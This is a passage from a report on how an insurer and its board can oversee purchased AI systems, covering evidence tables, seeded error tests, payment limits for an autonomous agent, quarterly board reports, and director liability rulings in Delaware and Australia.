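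Financial regulators also accept that the effort should vary. APRA (2026), which supervises Australian banks and insurers, expects them to monitor each use of AI in proportion to how critical it is and to involve humans in high-risk decisions. Singapore's draft guidelines, as summarised by Mondaq, ask for comprehensive measures from firms that integrate AI into their business processes and only basic policies from the rest. In August 2026, Fintech News Singapore reported that the regulator would finalise the guidelines soon.

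The table compares three purchases the insurer might make. The agent orders repairs and pays suppliers without asking anyone first.

| Evidence | Drafting tool | Claims system | Agent that acts without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of oversight | Essential, but one page is enough | Essential | Essential, with a list of everything the agent can do |
| Test on the insurer's own cases | Essential: about 50 drafts | Essential, with errors counted by type | Essential: whole tasks in an isolated copy |
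| Seeded error test | Optional | Essential before refusals go live | Essential: do supervisors stop harmful actions in time? |
| Audit log | Optional | Essential | Essential, with bank records to compare |
| Failure record | Optional | Essential | Essential |
| Outside audit or certificate | Optional | Optional | Optional for small sums, essential for large ones |
| Contract terms | Essential: notice before the tool gains new powers | Essential: logs, failure notices and reviewer tests | Essential: the same, and a right to suspend the agent at any time |

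The insurer needs little evidence about the drafting tool if customers don't rely on facts in its letters, because an employee reads each draft and a clumsy letter does little harm. If customers do rely on those facts, the employee may miss errors that matter. Physicians in the experiment on patient messages missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, although they could edit every one. If the tool drafts letters explaining why the insurer refused a claim, the insurer should ask for the same evidence as for the claims system.

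The insurer most needs to know how much money the agent could pay out before somebody stops it. Suppose the agent makes 40 payments an hour, averaging €600, and a fault makes every payment wrong. A supervisor who stops it after 15 minutes limits the loss to ten payments, or €6,000. If the fault begins at six in the evening and nobody checks until eight the next morning, the agent will have made 560 payments, worth €336,000.

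A daily limit of €20,000 would prevent most of that loss even if everyone was asleep, provided the insurer's own payment software enforces it and the agent cannot change it. The insurer should test the limit by trying to exceed it. The insurer also needs a way to pay suppliers while the agent is off, since APRA expects credible fallback processes wherever AI supports critical operations.

### What the board should see

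The board doesn't need the score sheet or the audit log. It needs to know whether people still control the system it approved. Walker and Fallon Smith suggest asking how many decisions the AI makes each day, how many a person reviews, and what happens when there are too many to review. They also want a senior person to have authority to switch the system off. A one-page quarterly report on the claims system could look like this, with invented figures:

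| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many recommendations does the system make each working day? | 400 |
| How many does a person review before they take effect? | 240 (60%), including every refusal |
| How well did reviewers do in the latest test? | In May they caught 144 of 200 planted errors (72%) and wrongly rejected 6 of 400 correct recommendations (1.5%) |
| What has changed since that test? | Vendor B moved to a new upstream model in June |
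| What serious failures occurred, and who found them? | Two: an adjuster found one the same day, and a policyholder found the other after nine weeks |
| Who can stop the system? | Two supervisors, in office hours; they last tried in April, and it took six minutes |

A director with no technical knowledge can see two problems. The 72% may be out of date because adjusters took the test before the model changed, and nobody can stop the automatic payments at night. The board also needs to see both test results together, because wrong rejections can outnumber the errors that reviewers correct.

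The board should set which decisions the system may make alone, what catch rate to require, and what happens if the result falls short. It might order management to suspend refusal recommendations whenever the catch rate drops below 60%. APRA expects boards to oversee such triggers so that the company acts in time when a system doesn't work as expected. Management can choose the planted errors, arrange the adjusters' shifts, investigate individual claims and negotiate with Vendor B. It should report serious failures to the board without waiting for the next quarterly report.

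Someone other than Vendor B or the claims director should compile the figures. In late 2025 APRA examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension trustees, and found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), which offers guidance for American directors, warns against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. Internal audit is the obvious alternative, but APRA found that many audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI, so the insurer may have to hire a specialist.

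### What the law expects of directors

Recent rulings in the United States and Australia suggest that directors are legally safer if they ask for such a report and respond to any problems it describes. Some directors may prefer not to receive one, because a written record of weak oversight could help someone sue them.

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to set up reporting on the company's main risks, and not to ignore clear warnings ("red flags") of illegal conduct or other serious wrongdoing. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors are liable for breaching it only if they acted in bad faith, and even gross negligence is not enough, according to Yim, Cohen and Weiden in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*.

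In August 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors and officers over a door plug that blew out of an aircraft in January 2024. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings from routine reports to the board. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) explains that the judge treated those reports as evidence that the directors were doing their duty. Yim and colleagues consider the ruling narrower than other recent ones and note that Boeing's board had spent years overhauling safety after two fatal crashes.

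Two rulings from September 2025 show that directors can face claims over how they oversee a company. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the court let a claim proceed against former directors and officers of Teligent, a bankrupt drug company, because the allegations came close to "an utter failure" to have any reporting system. The court also let shareholders pursue the directors of Regions Bank over illegal overdraft fees. The board had allegedly known about the fees but waited a year and a half to end them while it planned how to replace the income. *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the shareholders want the directors to pay $191 million personally. Both rulings came at an early stage, so neither established that the defendants had done wrong.

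None of these cases involved AI. By mid-May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The D&O Diary (2026) reported that shareholders sued directors and officers of Adobe in April and of Microsoft in June, but both suits arose from copyright disputes.

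If a Delaware court applied the same reasoning to an insurer, a report of a 30% catch rate would probably not make the directors liable, as long as they discussed and acted on it. They would be at greater risk of liability if they learned that the system was refusing claims illegally and kept it running because it saved money.

Australian directors face a stricter test. Section 180 of the Corporations Act requires reasonable care and diligence, so a regulator doesn't have to prove bad faith. In March 2026 the Federal Court ruled on allegations that directors and officers of Star, a casino company, had paid too little attention to money laundering. It cleared the seven non-executive directors but found that the former chief executive and the former chief lawyer had breached their duties. According to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*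 (2026), the chief executive received a A$700,000 penalty and a six-year ban from managing companies, and the lawyer received a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year ban. Both appealed in July.

The non-executives escaped liability largely because they could rely on management to bring risks to them. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* explains that this protection ends when directors have reason to doubt what management tells them. The judge also criticised minutes that did not show directors asking managers difficult questions. Executives who know that the board's papers understate a risk have to correct them. At an Australian insurer, for example, a claims director who knew that the catch rate had halved but gave the board last year's figure could be personally liable.

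Star's board packs were hundreds of pages long and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting, which is another reason to keep to a single page. The judge accepted that AI could help directors with long packs but said AI summaries cannot replace careful reading.

Regulators may also pursue the company itself. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for allegedly failing to oversee and test an AI system from another company. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026) concludes from this and similar cases that a business cannot safely rely on a vendor's assurances without checking them independently.

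### The cost to small vendors and waiting customers

Producing this evidence costs money, which burdens small vendors most. A €50,000 audit costs a vendor with €1 million in annual revenue 5% of that revenue, compared with 0.1% for a vendor with €50 million. If every buyer insisted on audits and certificates, only a few large vendors might remain in the market, and some of those refuse to negotiate their terms.

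Delay also harms customers. The insurer receives about 19,000 claims during a ten-week seeded error test. If the new system would settle each claim five days sooner, postponing it until the test ends would make policyholders wait about 96,000 extra days in total. APRA warns that businesses that fail to adopt AI may fall behind.

The insurer can avoid much of this burden by asking for more evidence only as the stakes rise. It could use the system for windscreen claims straight away, so those customers benefit while it tests adjusters on refusals. It could also choose evidence that small vendors can afford. A start-up may be unable to pay for a certificate, but it can export its logs, disclose its known defects and let the insurer plant errors. It may agree to this more readily than a large vendor would because it needs the customer.

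This approach depends on an honest judgement of the stakes. A claims department that wants a new system quickly has an incentive to describe it as a drafting tool, so someone outside the department should classify each purchase. The classification also has to change with the product. If an update lets the drafting tool send letters by itself, the insurer should switch that function off until it has the evidence it would have required from a new vendor.
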